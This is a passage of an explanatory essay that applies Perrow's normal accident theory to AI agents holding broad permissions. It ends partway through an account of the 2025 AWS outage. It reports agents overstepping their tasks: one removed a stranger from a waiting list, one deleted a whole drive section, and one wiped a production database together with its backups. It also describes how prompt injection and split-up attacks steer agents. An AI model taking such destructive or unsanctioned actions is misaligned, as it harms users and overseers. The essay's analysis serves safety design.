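# Normal accident theory and AI agents with broad permissions

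## Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Normal accident theory, which comes from the sociology of organizations, explains why some technologies keep having serious accidents even when competent people run them carefully. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He drew his cases mostly from reactors, chemical plants, aircraft, ships and dams. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other computer systems, often with no person acting between steps.

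### Three Mile Island

A reactor like those at Three Mile Island has two water circuits. Water in the primary circuit runs through the core under high pressure and picks up heat. That heat turns water in the secondary circuit to steam, which drives the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the secondary circuit's pumps stopped at Unit 2. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have, but reactor fuel keeps giving off heat for days after a shutdown, so it still has to be cooled.

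Perrow traced the accident to four failures, described in *Book Review*, a long summary of his book for a course at Ohio University. First, the pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked past some seals and produced a false control signal. Second, emergency pumps started, but they pushed against valves that workers had closed during maintenance two days earlier and not reopened. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. With no heat leaving the primary circuit, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let some coolant out. Third, the relief valve stuck open. Fourth, a light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, although the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. All four failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds.

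The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and about a third of the coolant escaped. No instrument measured the water level in the core. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank in which a cushion of steam absorbs shocks in the pipes. The pressurizer was filling up, and standard procedure was to keep it from filling completely, because without the steam cushion a shock can break pipes. The operators therefore cut back the emergency water that was cooling the core. The core overheated, and over half of it melted. The NRC reports no detectable health effects on workers or the public.

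In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, Perrow writes that three of the four failures had happened before and that operators would have easily handled any of the four on its own. The same reactor had already shut down twelve times for feedwater problems, according to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). The relief valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants and once at this one, according to Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. One operator knew of about five valves left in the wrong position during the unit's short life. Perrow writes that the remaining failure was in a newly installed safety device. This description fits the indicator light, which the plant had added after the relief valve's earlier failure.

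The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow blamed the system, and the best evidence for his view comes from other plants. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Derivan, the shift supervisor there, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that his crew also cut back the emergency water. Davis-Besse was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the crew found the open valve before it did any damage. After Three Mile Island the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, told plants to keep the water on. Several months later another plant followed the new instruction, which proved dangerous, and the rule went back to something close to the old one. The right action depended on the kind of accident, and crews had to act before they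 could know which kind they were facing.

Perrow is less persuasive on whether anyone could have foreseen the sequence. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power utility, had described its dynamics in a memo that reached the NRC in November 1977 and the manufacturer eleven months before the accident. Perrow answers that utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and that people can tell which warning mattered only after the accident. That is a fair defence of the operators but a weaker one of the manufacturer, whose own engineers had also asked it to alert the plants.

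### Two kinds of accident

In a component failure accident, one part fails, or several fail in a sequence that the designers anticipated. In a system accident, two or more failures interact in a way that neither designers nor operators anticipated. Perrow also calls this second kind a "normal accident". Both kinds begin with the failure of some part, often a trivial one, and the same plant can have either. Perrow classes the partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a component failure accident. A loose sheet of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

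He also reserves the word "accident" for damage that reaches a whole subsystem or more. A broken valve that disables only itself, or the unit around it, is an "incident". By his estimate, about 90 percent of the roughly 3,000 event reports that the US nuclear industry filed each year described incidents. Of the remaining 300 or so, perhaps 5 to 10 percent were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. As far as the Ohio review could establish, the industry's accidents had harmed nobody outside the plants.

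Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it is inherent in the system, however often it happens. In the later edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) compares this with death, which is normal for everyone but happens to each person only once. He had made a bolder claim in 1981, when he called such accidents "infrequent, but far from rare". He had counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the short history of US nuclear power, and he expected about sixteen more within five years. The book's definition includes no rate, which makes the claim safer but harder to test, because a long period without an accident does not refute it.

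### Complexity and coupling

Perrow attributes system accidents to two properties. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned sequences that people cannot see, or cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling is a lack of time, slack and alternatives, so a change in one part affects others before anyone can intervene.

One of Perrow's cases of complex interaction is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The crew felt only a slight jar, but the wreck had cut a gash in the hull where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it, and then leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room. In the hotter air it evaporated into an explosive gas, and a spark set it off. The crew, perhaps not realizing that oil was burning,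 turned water hoses on the fire and spread it. The oil reached the engine room because the compartments were next to one another, though no designer had connected the cargo to the engines.

Misunderstanding a sign of trouble can be as damaging as missing it. At Three Mile Island, an instrument recorded a sudden spike of pressure, and the operators dismissed it as a probable malfunction. They had some reason to, since other instruments were malfunctioning. Perrow thinks people typically fit strange readings into the explanation they already have and discount the ones that don't fit.

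Coupling is easier to quantify. If the water supply failed, the steam generators in Babcock and Wilcox's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, while operators of other firms' designs had fifteen or thirty minutes. Babcock and Wilcox's design was commercially attractive because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped.

In *Accidents, Normal* Perrow lists the marks by which to recognize each property. The table shortens them.

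| Interactions | Complex | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Parts close together | Parts spread apart |
| Connections | One part serves several others | Each connection has one use |
| Subsystems | Interconnected | Segregated |
| Substitutes | Limited | Easy to find |
| Feedback loops | Many | Few |
| Controls | Multiple, and affecting one another | Single-purpose and separate |
| Information | Indirect | Direct |
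| Understanding of the process | Limited | Extensive |
| **Coupling** | **Tight** | **Loose** |
| Delay | Not possible | Possible |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Changeable |
| Ways to reach the goal | One | Several |
| Slack in supplies, equipment, staff | Little | Some |
| Buffers and backups | Only those designed in | Others turn up by luck |
| Substitutions | Limited, and designed in | Others turn up by luck |

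A single part can serve several others, as when a heat exchanger cools one process and warms another. When it fails, both processes fail from the same cause, which is called a common-cause failure, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. Engineers often choose such arrangements to use heat that would otherwise go to waste.

The entries on buffers and substitutions describe what remains possible once something has gone wrong. People can improvise in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one they depend largely on safety devices planned in advance. Perrow allows for some luck even there. At Three Mile Island, for example, two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a core kept the coolant moving. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

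"Complex" in this sense has little to do with size or sophistication. Producing fighter aircraft is complicated, but Perrow counts it as linear because the steps follow a planned and visible order. An unplanned interaction can also be easy to understand if people can see it. A crane operator whose load is about to fall on a boiler, for example, knows exactly what will happen next. Perrow stresses that linear interactions predominate in all systems, which differ only in degree. The Ohio review suggests that perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear in vulnerable systems, compared with 99 percent in others. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but they show how small a share of hidden connections might be enough to make a system vulnerable.

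Neither property is enough on its own to cause a normal accident. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Normal Accidents* gives the example of two components whose failures start a fire and silence the fire alarm. This combination is unexpected and dangerous, but it does not lead to a normal accident if there is enough time to solve the problem before it becomes critical.

### The chart

Perrow placed systems on a chart whose horizontal axis runs from linear to complex interactions and whose vertical axis runs from loose coupling at the bottom to tight coupling at the top. He expected system accidents in the corner where interactions are complex and coupling is tight, which is where he placed nuclear plants.

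A dam is just as tightly coupled, but linear. When one part fails, the engineers may be unable to stop the rest from failing, but they can understand that a component failed. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its parts affect one another in many unplanned ways, which Perrow says universities value, but somebody can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Perrow classes an assembly line as linear and loosely coupled, and a failure in the middle of the line will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

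Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgment, and others can place them differently. The Ohio review uses the assembly line to illustrate *tight* coupling, since a line has to respond promptly to a breakdown at any stage. The two properties also may not vary independently. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026), a paper on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, treats tight coupling as a source of interactive complexity. If Perrow is right about dams, they are a counterexample to any strict version of that view. The chart is most useful as a set of questions to ask about a system.

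A system's coupling and complexity can also change over time. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible, and aircraft engines became more linear when jet engines replaced piston engines.

### What is inevitable

Perrow's argument for inevitability starts from the premise that every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings. Builders therefore add safeguards, including redundancy (backup parts or checks for when the first one fails). In an interactively complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way no one planned for and defeat the safeguards. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble can spread through part or all of it before the operators understand what is happening. In a system with both properties, such interactions are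 bound to occur at some time, and better training or equipment cannot rule them out.

Perrow does not claim that most accidents are normal accidents. Component failure accidents are far more common, people could prevent them, and he counts several famous disasters as preventable too. In his 1981 article, he also acknowledges that backups, good equipment and training help prevent accidents and limit the damage.

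A system accident need not be a catastrophe. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential. None had the same outcome, because a catastrophe also requires other conditions to coincide, such as the wrong wind, a population close by and no warning. Perrow regards this as one reason people keep building risky systems.

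Another limit of the theory emerged from the year 2000 problem. Many people feared that programs storing only the last two digits of a year would all fail when 2000 arrived and bring down much else. Programmers fixed much of the problem beforehand, and the failures that still occurred stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that his theory suits single systems with fixed, rigid connections, though these systems may be only loosely connected to others. The fact that many computers are linked therefore doesn't prove that they are tightly coupled.

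His definition also changed. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves "normal accident" for cases in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" but failures still interact and cascade. By that standard, it is doubtful that Three Mile Island was a normal accident. Perrow concedes in *Accidents, Normal* that the people running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, and three auxiliary pumps had been out of service for two weeks in breach of federal rules. The definition in the 1984 book is more useful for judging recorded events because it depends only on whether the failures interacted in an unanticipated way, not on how hard people tried to be safe.

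### Agents, permissions and credentials

The AI models discussed here are programs that take in text and produce text, and a model on its own changes nothing in other systems. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools, with little or no human action between steps. A tool is an ordinary program that does one kind of job, such as searching a mailbox or altering a customer's record. To call a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the details. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

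Suppose a shop uses an agent to settle a complaint from a customer who paid twice. The agent's first two tool calls only read data, one to find the complaint in the mailbox and the other to look up the payments. The third call sends a refund and the fourth emails the customer, and the shop can't be sure of getting back either the money or the message.

A permission is the technical ability to perform a given kind of action (read, write, delete, send, spend) on a given system. This differs from the everyday sense of the word, which implies that someone has approved the action. If the shop tells its agent never to delete customer records but leaves it able to do so, the agent still has that permission.

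A credential is a key, password or token that proves to a system that its holder has certain permissions. A token is a string of characters that works much like a password, but programs usually present it instead of people. An ordinary credential check establishes what the holder can do, but not what the holder is trying to achieve or whether the action makes sense. One credential can carry many permissions, and unless the system has further checks, it works for any person or program that finds it.

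A broadly permissioned deployment is an AI agent set up with access to many connected systems, including some that its current task does not need. For example, a shop would have one if the agent that answers complaints could also change prices, pay suppliers and erase the customer database.

Finally, companies that run software commonly keep a test version of a system, called the staging environment, apart from the live version, called the production environment. Engineers use staging to try out changes where a mistake should do little harm, while production holds the real customers' records. The two are deliberately similar, because a test on a very different system would prove little. A command to empty a database may be routine in staging but destroy those records in production, and the only difference between the two environments can be an address, a name or a credential.

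A broadly permissioned deployment belongs in the same corner of Perrow's chart as the nuclear plant if its permissions let small failures in separate systems interact in ways that nobody planned, and its actions take effect faster than people can respond. System accidents are then inherent in it, and some could be severe, meaning that they stop a major service, destroy data that nobody can readily restore, or harm people outside the deployment. If either property is absent, or if engineers can remove it without giving up too much, Perrow's theory gives no reason to think such accidents are inevitable, and the remaining failures are the kind that careful work can prevent.

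## How broad permissions create unexpected interactions

An agent connects the systems it can use, so its permissions can make a deployment interactively complex. How complex depends on how broad the permissions are, meaning how many systems the agent can reach, what it can do in each, and how far its credentials overlap.

### Reach, power and overlap

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a case that shows all three. A programmer uses an older kind of token to connect a coding assistant to GitHub, which stores code in repositories. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the programmer can open. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two tools, both read-only. Its reach is too wide for that task because it covers every repository, and its power is too great because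 it includes writing. Because the same token opens every repository, any mishap with it affects them all at once.

The three aspects can vary independently. An agent that can read fifty databases but change none has wide reach and little power, while one that can do anything to a single test database has narrow reach and a lot of power. Even two agents with narrow jobs can share credentials. If an administrator cancels their shared key because one agent misbehaved, the other stops working too.

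Software accounts had excess permissions before AI agents existed. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its current task requires. But the coding assistant's next task may be to repair a fault, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. It is therefore easier to grant broad permissions once than to keep granting narrow ones.

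Agents also seem to be getting more powerful. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 publicly listed agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether anyone ran the tools.

### Where each mark of complexity comes from

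*Accidents, Normal* lists eight marks of interactive complexity. In an agent deployment, some of these come from the agent's permissions, and others come from the model or the systems behind its tools. Narrowing the permissions can remove only the first group.

The list begins with parts that sit close together, like the compartments of the *Dauntless Colocotronis*. Physical distance matters little to software, but an agent's context, the text the model works from when it writes its next request, brings information together in a similar way. The agent's permissions determine which sources it can read into that context, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a database, and anything it reads from them can end up in its next action.

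*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with an employee who asks an agent to prepare an expense report. The agent reads a bank statement with a restaurant charge, a calendar with a matching lunch, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a search history containing a query about non-compete clauses. It then sends the employee's manager a report suggesting that the employee is looking for another job. The agent could infer this only by combining the records, and it did so even though every tool worked properly and nobody attacked it.

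Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 synthetic tasks on this pattern and gave them to six models. On average, the models completed 98.0 percent of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 percent. The disclosure rate is high partly because every record the agent needed also contained part of the secret, and it does not estimate how often such leaks happen in real use. The result does show that models cannot be relied on to keep pieces of information separate when their permissions give them access to all of them.

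Shared connections, where one part serves several others, come from overlapping credentials. When a token that opens six systems expires, the agent loses access to all six at once, and whoever investigates sees what look like six separate faults, though they have one cause. The model is also a shared part. Stein points out that many agents run on the same models, so a flaw in a widely used one affects every agent built on it.

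Broad permissions connect subsystems almost by definition. Harmful feedback loops also depend on how the model behaves. Suppose an agent writes in a customer's record that a refund "seems justified", and a week later it reads the note as proof that somebody approved the refund. The loop exists because the agent can both read and write the record, but it does harm only because the model mistakes its own guess for an approval.

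A different loop starts when an agent has a setback. *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, a 2026 test of eleven models, found that many agents then quickly moved to broader, more powerful tools, although weaker ones would have been enough. This tendency comes from the model, and the permissions only make it possible to act on it.

Controls that affect one another come mainly from the systems behind the tools. Each system has its own rules, usually written by people who were not thinking about the other systems. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tools and three network zones. One tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and the third in A and C. Every pair of tools shares a zone, but no zone allows all three, so an administrator who checked only the pairs would approve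 a combination that the rules forbid.

The model can make such interactions worse by treating the result of one check as approval for something else. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested this with "skills", which are packaged procedures that an agent can load and reuse. They asked five models to install a harmful skill. On average, the models did so in 1.1 percent of trials, but in 83.9 percent when a harmless-looking review skill had first given an endorsement. Claude Opus 4.6 installed the harmful skill in 25 percent of trials after an endorsement, a much lower rate than the other models.

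The agent's tools provide indirect information. If a tool's reply shows that a system accepted a request but not whether the change took place, it has the same weakness as the indicator light at Three Mile Island. The staff may then rely on the agent's summary, which can introduce further errors from the model.

Limited understanding comes mainly from the model. Schneider and colleagues assume that nobody can predict at the start of a session which tools an agent will choose. Agents sometimes choose tools for trivial reasons. *FORTIS*, another 2026 test of tool choice, found that models preferred tools that required fewer details, even when they had the details needed to use a more limited tool.

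The remaining mark, a lack of substitutes, depends on the systems and the organization around them rather than on the agent's permissions. If nobody at a shop remembers how to issue a refund by hand, the shop has no substitute for its agent.

Narrower permissions would therefore leave the model unpredictable and some replies misleading, but these faults would have fewer ways to combine. Stein similarly attributes the tendency to misbehave to the model, and says its tools determine whether that tendency does damage.

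### The agent as a hub

A company's systems are usually linked only where someone has built a link. For example, the payment system may send daily totals to the accounting system, while the mailbox is connected to neither. An agent with access to all three can carry information from any one to any other, creating links that nobody programmed or included in a diagram of the company's systems.

The number of possible links grows faster than the number of systems. An agent connected to *n* systems joins *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 systems give 10 pairs and 20 systems give 190. It also joins *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, or 1,140 for 20 systems. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each combination would need about 16 hours for the pairs and 95 hours for the triples. Even this review would be superficial, because each system offers several permissions and the order of the steps matters. For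 example, copying data from the accounts to the mailbox has different risks from copying it the other way.

Most of these combinations are harmless. For harm to occur, one system must contain something worth protecting, another must allow an action that can damage or expose it, and a task must lead the agent from one to the other. Harm usually also requires a mistake. Combining a weather forecast with a staff calendar, for example, creates little opportunity for such harm.

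Schneider and colleagues give a rough idea of how many combinations need a closer look. They wrote 16 security policies for a catalogue of 32 tools and counted the combinations that could break them. Under the laxer of two rules, which mainly keeps sensitive data away from tools that send things outside the organization, about a third of pairs and nearly half of triples failed. Under the stricter rule, which also requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the combination, 71 percent of pairs failed. These shares depend on the catalogue, and a combination that could break a policy is still far from causing an accident. But if a third of pairs fail even the laxer rule, dangerous combinations are too common for a reviewer to ignore.

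Xie and colleagues tested whether agents actually use dangerous combinations of skills, giving nine models 150 pairs of skills. One skill in each pair could only look for things, such as devices or access settings, and the other could act on them. The models never caused harm with only the searching skill, and they did so in 1.4 percent of trials with only the acting skill. With both, they caused harm in an average of 33.6 percent of trials, although the instructions described an ordinary task and did not tell them to combine the skills in a harmful way.

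Part of this contrast was inevitable, since a skill that only reads cannot change anything. The differences between models are more informative. The rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4. It was 48.1 percent for GPT-5.5, compared with 4.4 percent for the earlier GPT-5.4. The same permissions can be fairly safe with one model and dangerous with another, and a newer model is not necessarily safer. All the harm occurred in mock systems, and the researchers had chosen pairs that could cause it.

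### Three safe permissions

The expense report had only one clear failure, the agent's needless remark about the employee's plans. A system accident involves at least two failures. An invented case shows how separate approvals can make such an accident possible.

A shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints. The customer service manager lets it read the complaints mailbox, which seems safe because reading changes nothing. The staff handbook manager lets it add pages on how to handle unusual cases. This also seems safe, because only employees can see the handbook and they can correct mistakes. The website manager lets it copy handbook pages marked "help" to the public site, which seems safe because those pages have only ever contained general advice and nothing private.

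One day the agent settles a complaint about a late delivery of medicine and writes a handbook page about it. It mistakenly leaves the customer's name and address in the text. It also leaves the "help" mark on the page, which it had started from a copy of an old help page. When the agent next updates the website, it publishes the customer's details.

Either mistake alone would have done little harm. Without the mark, the customers' details would have stayed inside the shop, and if the page had contained no details, the public would have seen only slightly odd advice. Each manager could have been right about the permission they approved at the time, but each approval relied on an assumption that another permission made false. The handbook was private until the agent could publish from it, and its help pages were free of customers' details until the agent could read complaints and write pages.

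One person looking at all three permissions together might well have noticed the route. That becomes harder with 20 systems, each with a different manager.

### The confused deputy

Programmers had this problem long before AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the best-known account, tells what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" from a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, let users name a file for debugging information. To collect statistics on how people used the compiler, the company also gave it permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file.

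The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the output file. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added a permission. Discovering this in advance would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Attempts to repair the rules made them more complicated, and by Hardy's last count the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". New exceptions opened security holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke legitimate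 programs.

An agent is in the same position as the compiler, but it has many more sources of authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who asks for a task, the model that chooses an action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. It recommends tracing both who passed authority to whom and where information came from and can go. In the shop, the record of authority would show no problem, because a manager had approved every action. The problem would show only in the path of the information, from mailbox to handbook to website. The paper's review of 89 sources identifies limits on the combined effect of several authorized actions as one of the main gaps in current practice.

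### Numbers, opacity and long tasks

*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary, places interactive complexity in the interfaces between parts. *Book Review*, the Ohio summary of Perrow, instead defines a complex system as one with so many parts that more than one is likely to be faulty at any time. That is a good reason to expect failures to coincide, but it doesn't explain why they would affect one another. Three permissions were enough to cause trouble in the shop, while a hundred agents that can each use only one employee's calendar would hardly interact at all.

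The model's opacity is also a separate issue from its permissions. People often cannot tell why a model made a particular request, which makes it harder to predict which links an agent will use. But an opaque model that can only read a weather forecast cannot spread its mistakes. Hardy's compiler destroyed the bills even though it was an ordinary program that ran as written.

Errors can also accumulate over one long task. If an agent mistakes dollars for euros at the third step and uses the wrong figure in the next forty, the result may be disastrous, but it comes from one failure carried through a sequence that anybody could trace. Perrow would call it a component failure accident. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that a series of individually approved operations can produce an outcome nobody authorized. That is a sound objection to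 approving operations one at a time, but it applies to both the currency mistake and the shop's handbook. Only in the handbook case did separate failures interact to cause harm, through a link nobody had planned for.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Some dangerous combinations are already known. The software developer Simon Willison calls one the "lethal trifecta". An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content that strangers can write, and can send information out (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Language models follow instructions in the text they read and cannot reliably tell who wrote them. A stranger can therefore get the agent to send out private data by putting a request in an email or on a web page.

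As Parkinson and colleagues note, this danger comes from the combination of permissions an agent holds, not from any single call. Companies have usually fixed their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. Willison worries more about users who combine tools from different suppliers, which a common standard called the Model Context Protocol makes easy. Each supplier can secure its own tool but can't control what users combine it with. Sometimes a single tool has all the permissions needed. GitHub's official tool for agents could read issues written by strangers, open private repositories and publish their contents.

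Once a combination is well known, an accident caused by it is hard to call unanticipated. It might still surprise the person who set up a particular deployment, but better training or a simple rule could have prevented it. Publicizing dangerous combinations therefore gradually moves accidents out of Perrow's inevitable category. This helps only with combinations that someone has noticed, and the incident with the shop's handbook involved neither a stranger's instructions nor attempted theft.

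### Attacks and accidents

Much of the evidence on dangerous combinations comes from research on attacks. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) observes that earlier work on tracking data flow through agents has largely focused on the kind of attack Willison describes. An accident can involve the same permissions, used in the same sequence, as an attack. For example, an old memo telling staff to delete a set of records can mislead an agent just as a planted instruction can, without anyone intending harm.

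Attacks and accidents differ in how the agent comes to take a dangerous route. An attacker can search for a combination that works and keep trying until one does. An accident happens only if ordinary work leads the agent to such a combination and the necessary mistakes coincide. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers divided a harmful goal into steps that each looked almost harmless. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time across eight models. The experiment shows that dangerous routes exist and that agents can follow them to the end. It provides no estimate of how often an agent would take one by chance, because the researchers arranged every step.

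Schneider and colleagues also cite tests of 20 open-source agent applications, in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool. The same caution applies to this count, because a combination of tools that an attacker can exploit may never arise in normal use.

A partial safeguard is also more useful against accidents than against attacks. Willison dismisses products that claim to stop 95 percent of attacks, because attackers will concentrate on whatever still gets through. Nobody is looking for gaps when an accident happens, so a safeguard that blocked 95 percent of the dangerous routes would prevent about 95 percent of the accidents, provided that ordinary work was no more likely to lead agents down an open route than a blocked one.

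## How agent actions become tightly coupled

The links an agent creates between systems are less dangerous if someone can step in before a mistake spreads through them. In the shop with the three permissions, a day's delay between writing a handbook page and publishing it would have given an employee a chance to notice the customer's address. Whether people get that chance depends on coupling, the other of Perrow's two properties.

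Perrow developed his criteria for tight coupling mainly with physical plants in mind, and agents meet only some of them. Unlike a reactor that needs cooling, an agent can usually delay its next tool call with little harm except to the schedule. It can also change the order of its steps or find another way to its goal, both of which Perrow counts as signs of loose coupling. But agents are tightly coupled in other ways, because they leave little slack between steps and there may be few buffers or substitutes once an action has taken effect.

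### Comparing spread with response

Since the list gives a mixed answer, a more direct test is whether harm spreads faster than people can detect it and respond. Suppose a mistake becomes final or reaches another system after time *s*, and people need time *d* to notice it and a further time *r* to act. Coupling is tight when *s* < *d* + *r*. The test applies to one kind of action in one deployment, so the same agent may be loosely coupled when it edits a draft and tightly coupled when it sends a payment.

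Suppose an agent makes one change every 5 seconds and an employee checks its work every 10 minutes. The agent can make 120 changes before anyone looks. If each change takes 30 seconds to review, the employee will also fall behind, reviewing only 20 changes in the time the agent takes to make 120.

Now suppose that the systems hold every deletion for 15 minutes before making it final. The agent works as fast as before, but the next check now comes at least five minutes before any deletion becomes final. That is enough time if the employee looks at deletions first and can cancel them, but not if only an absent administrator can cancel them. The hold does not delay emails or payments.

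These speeds are realistic for a fast agent. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In the median step, the model took 4.9 seconds to produce its output and the tools took 0.1 seconds to run. A minority of slow steps raised the average to about 28 seconds, and many calls only read data, so one agent would rarely make 120 changes in ten minutes, though several working at once easily could.

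The developers were slower and less regular. After an agent finished, the median wait for the developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. Although these waits measure how long developers took to return to a finished task, not how often they checked a running one, they make a ten-minute gap between checks plausible.

When people carry out a task themselves, their thinking time provides slack, but an agent removes most of that slack. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), the gap between an agent's requests depends on how long the tools take, not on how long a person thinks.

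Some users approve each action an agent takes, but this becomes less practical as tasks get longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Anthropic reads this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring is reasonable for loosely coupled work, but if an action takes effect at once, the user can't interrupt it in time.

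People often have no time to interrupt an agent. Half of the requests that Zhu and colleagues recorded finished within 38 seconds. People may therefore have no real chance to catch a mistake until the task is over, when recovery depends on whether they can undo it.

### Actions that people cannot take back

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context from the changes the agent has made in the outside world. Software can always restore the context by cutting it back to an earlier point, but it can only sometimes reverse the changes. The paper treats a task's reversibility as dependent on the agent's tools, so people can know it before the agent starts.

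Whether an agent can reverse an action depends on what has happened around the tool as well as on the tool itself. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was exploring a booking system and removed another member from a waiting list to see what it could do. It could not restore the person's place. Putting the name back at the end of the queue would not undo the harm, even though a tool list with both "add" and "remove" might have suggested that the removal was reversible.

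Buffers can fail in a similar way. In another of their cases, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files, but it deleted an entire section of the drive. The computer had a recycle bin, but the agent's command bypassed it, and attempts at recovery largely failed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the harm from an early mistake like this includes the later corrections it makes impossible.

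Irreversible calls appear to be rare. Anthropic classified only 0.8 percent of nearly a million tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, an agent making one call every five seconds would make an irreversible one about every ten minutes. Claude also judged each call in isolation, so the figure may leave out calls that are easy to reverse on their own but lead to effects that people cannot reverse.

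An agent's actions become tightly coupled because many systems act automatically when a record changes. Suppose a shop's agent wrongly marks a product as discontinued with a single tool call. Working as intended, the website withdraws the product, the purchasing system cancels the next delivery, and a mailing program emails waiting customers that their orders are cancelled. An employee can correct the record in seconds but cannot recall the emails, and the supplier may already have sold the stock to someone else.

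Shared storage can spread a mistake without any trigger. If an agent saves the wrong exchange rate in a common spreadsheet, every program that reads it afterwards uses that rate. Other agents may not catch the error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent can accept another's error as valid input and pass it on, often with wider consequences at each step. It cites a test of three agents working in sequence, where the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

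Storing a backup with the original lets one action destroy both. An agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Automation can act faster than people can respond, even when no AI agent is involved. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had a major outage on October 19 and 20, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the outage began and spread, and gives times in US Pacific time.

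DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that translates names into network addresses. For the Northern Virginia region, a program called the Planner regularly produced new lists of addresses, called plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into the directory. The copies ran independently in separate locations so that if one failed, the others could continue.

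That night one Enactor was unusually delayed and had to keep retrying its updates. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them. The second Enactor then started its usual clean-up to delete plans much older than its own. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked only once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the one in use, and that check was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which had just come into use.

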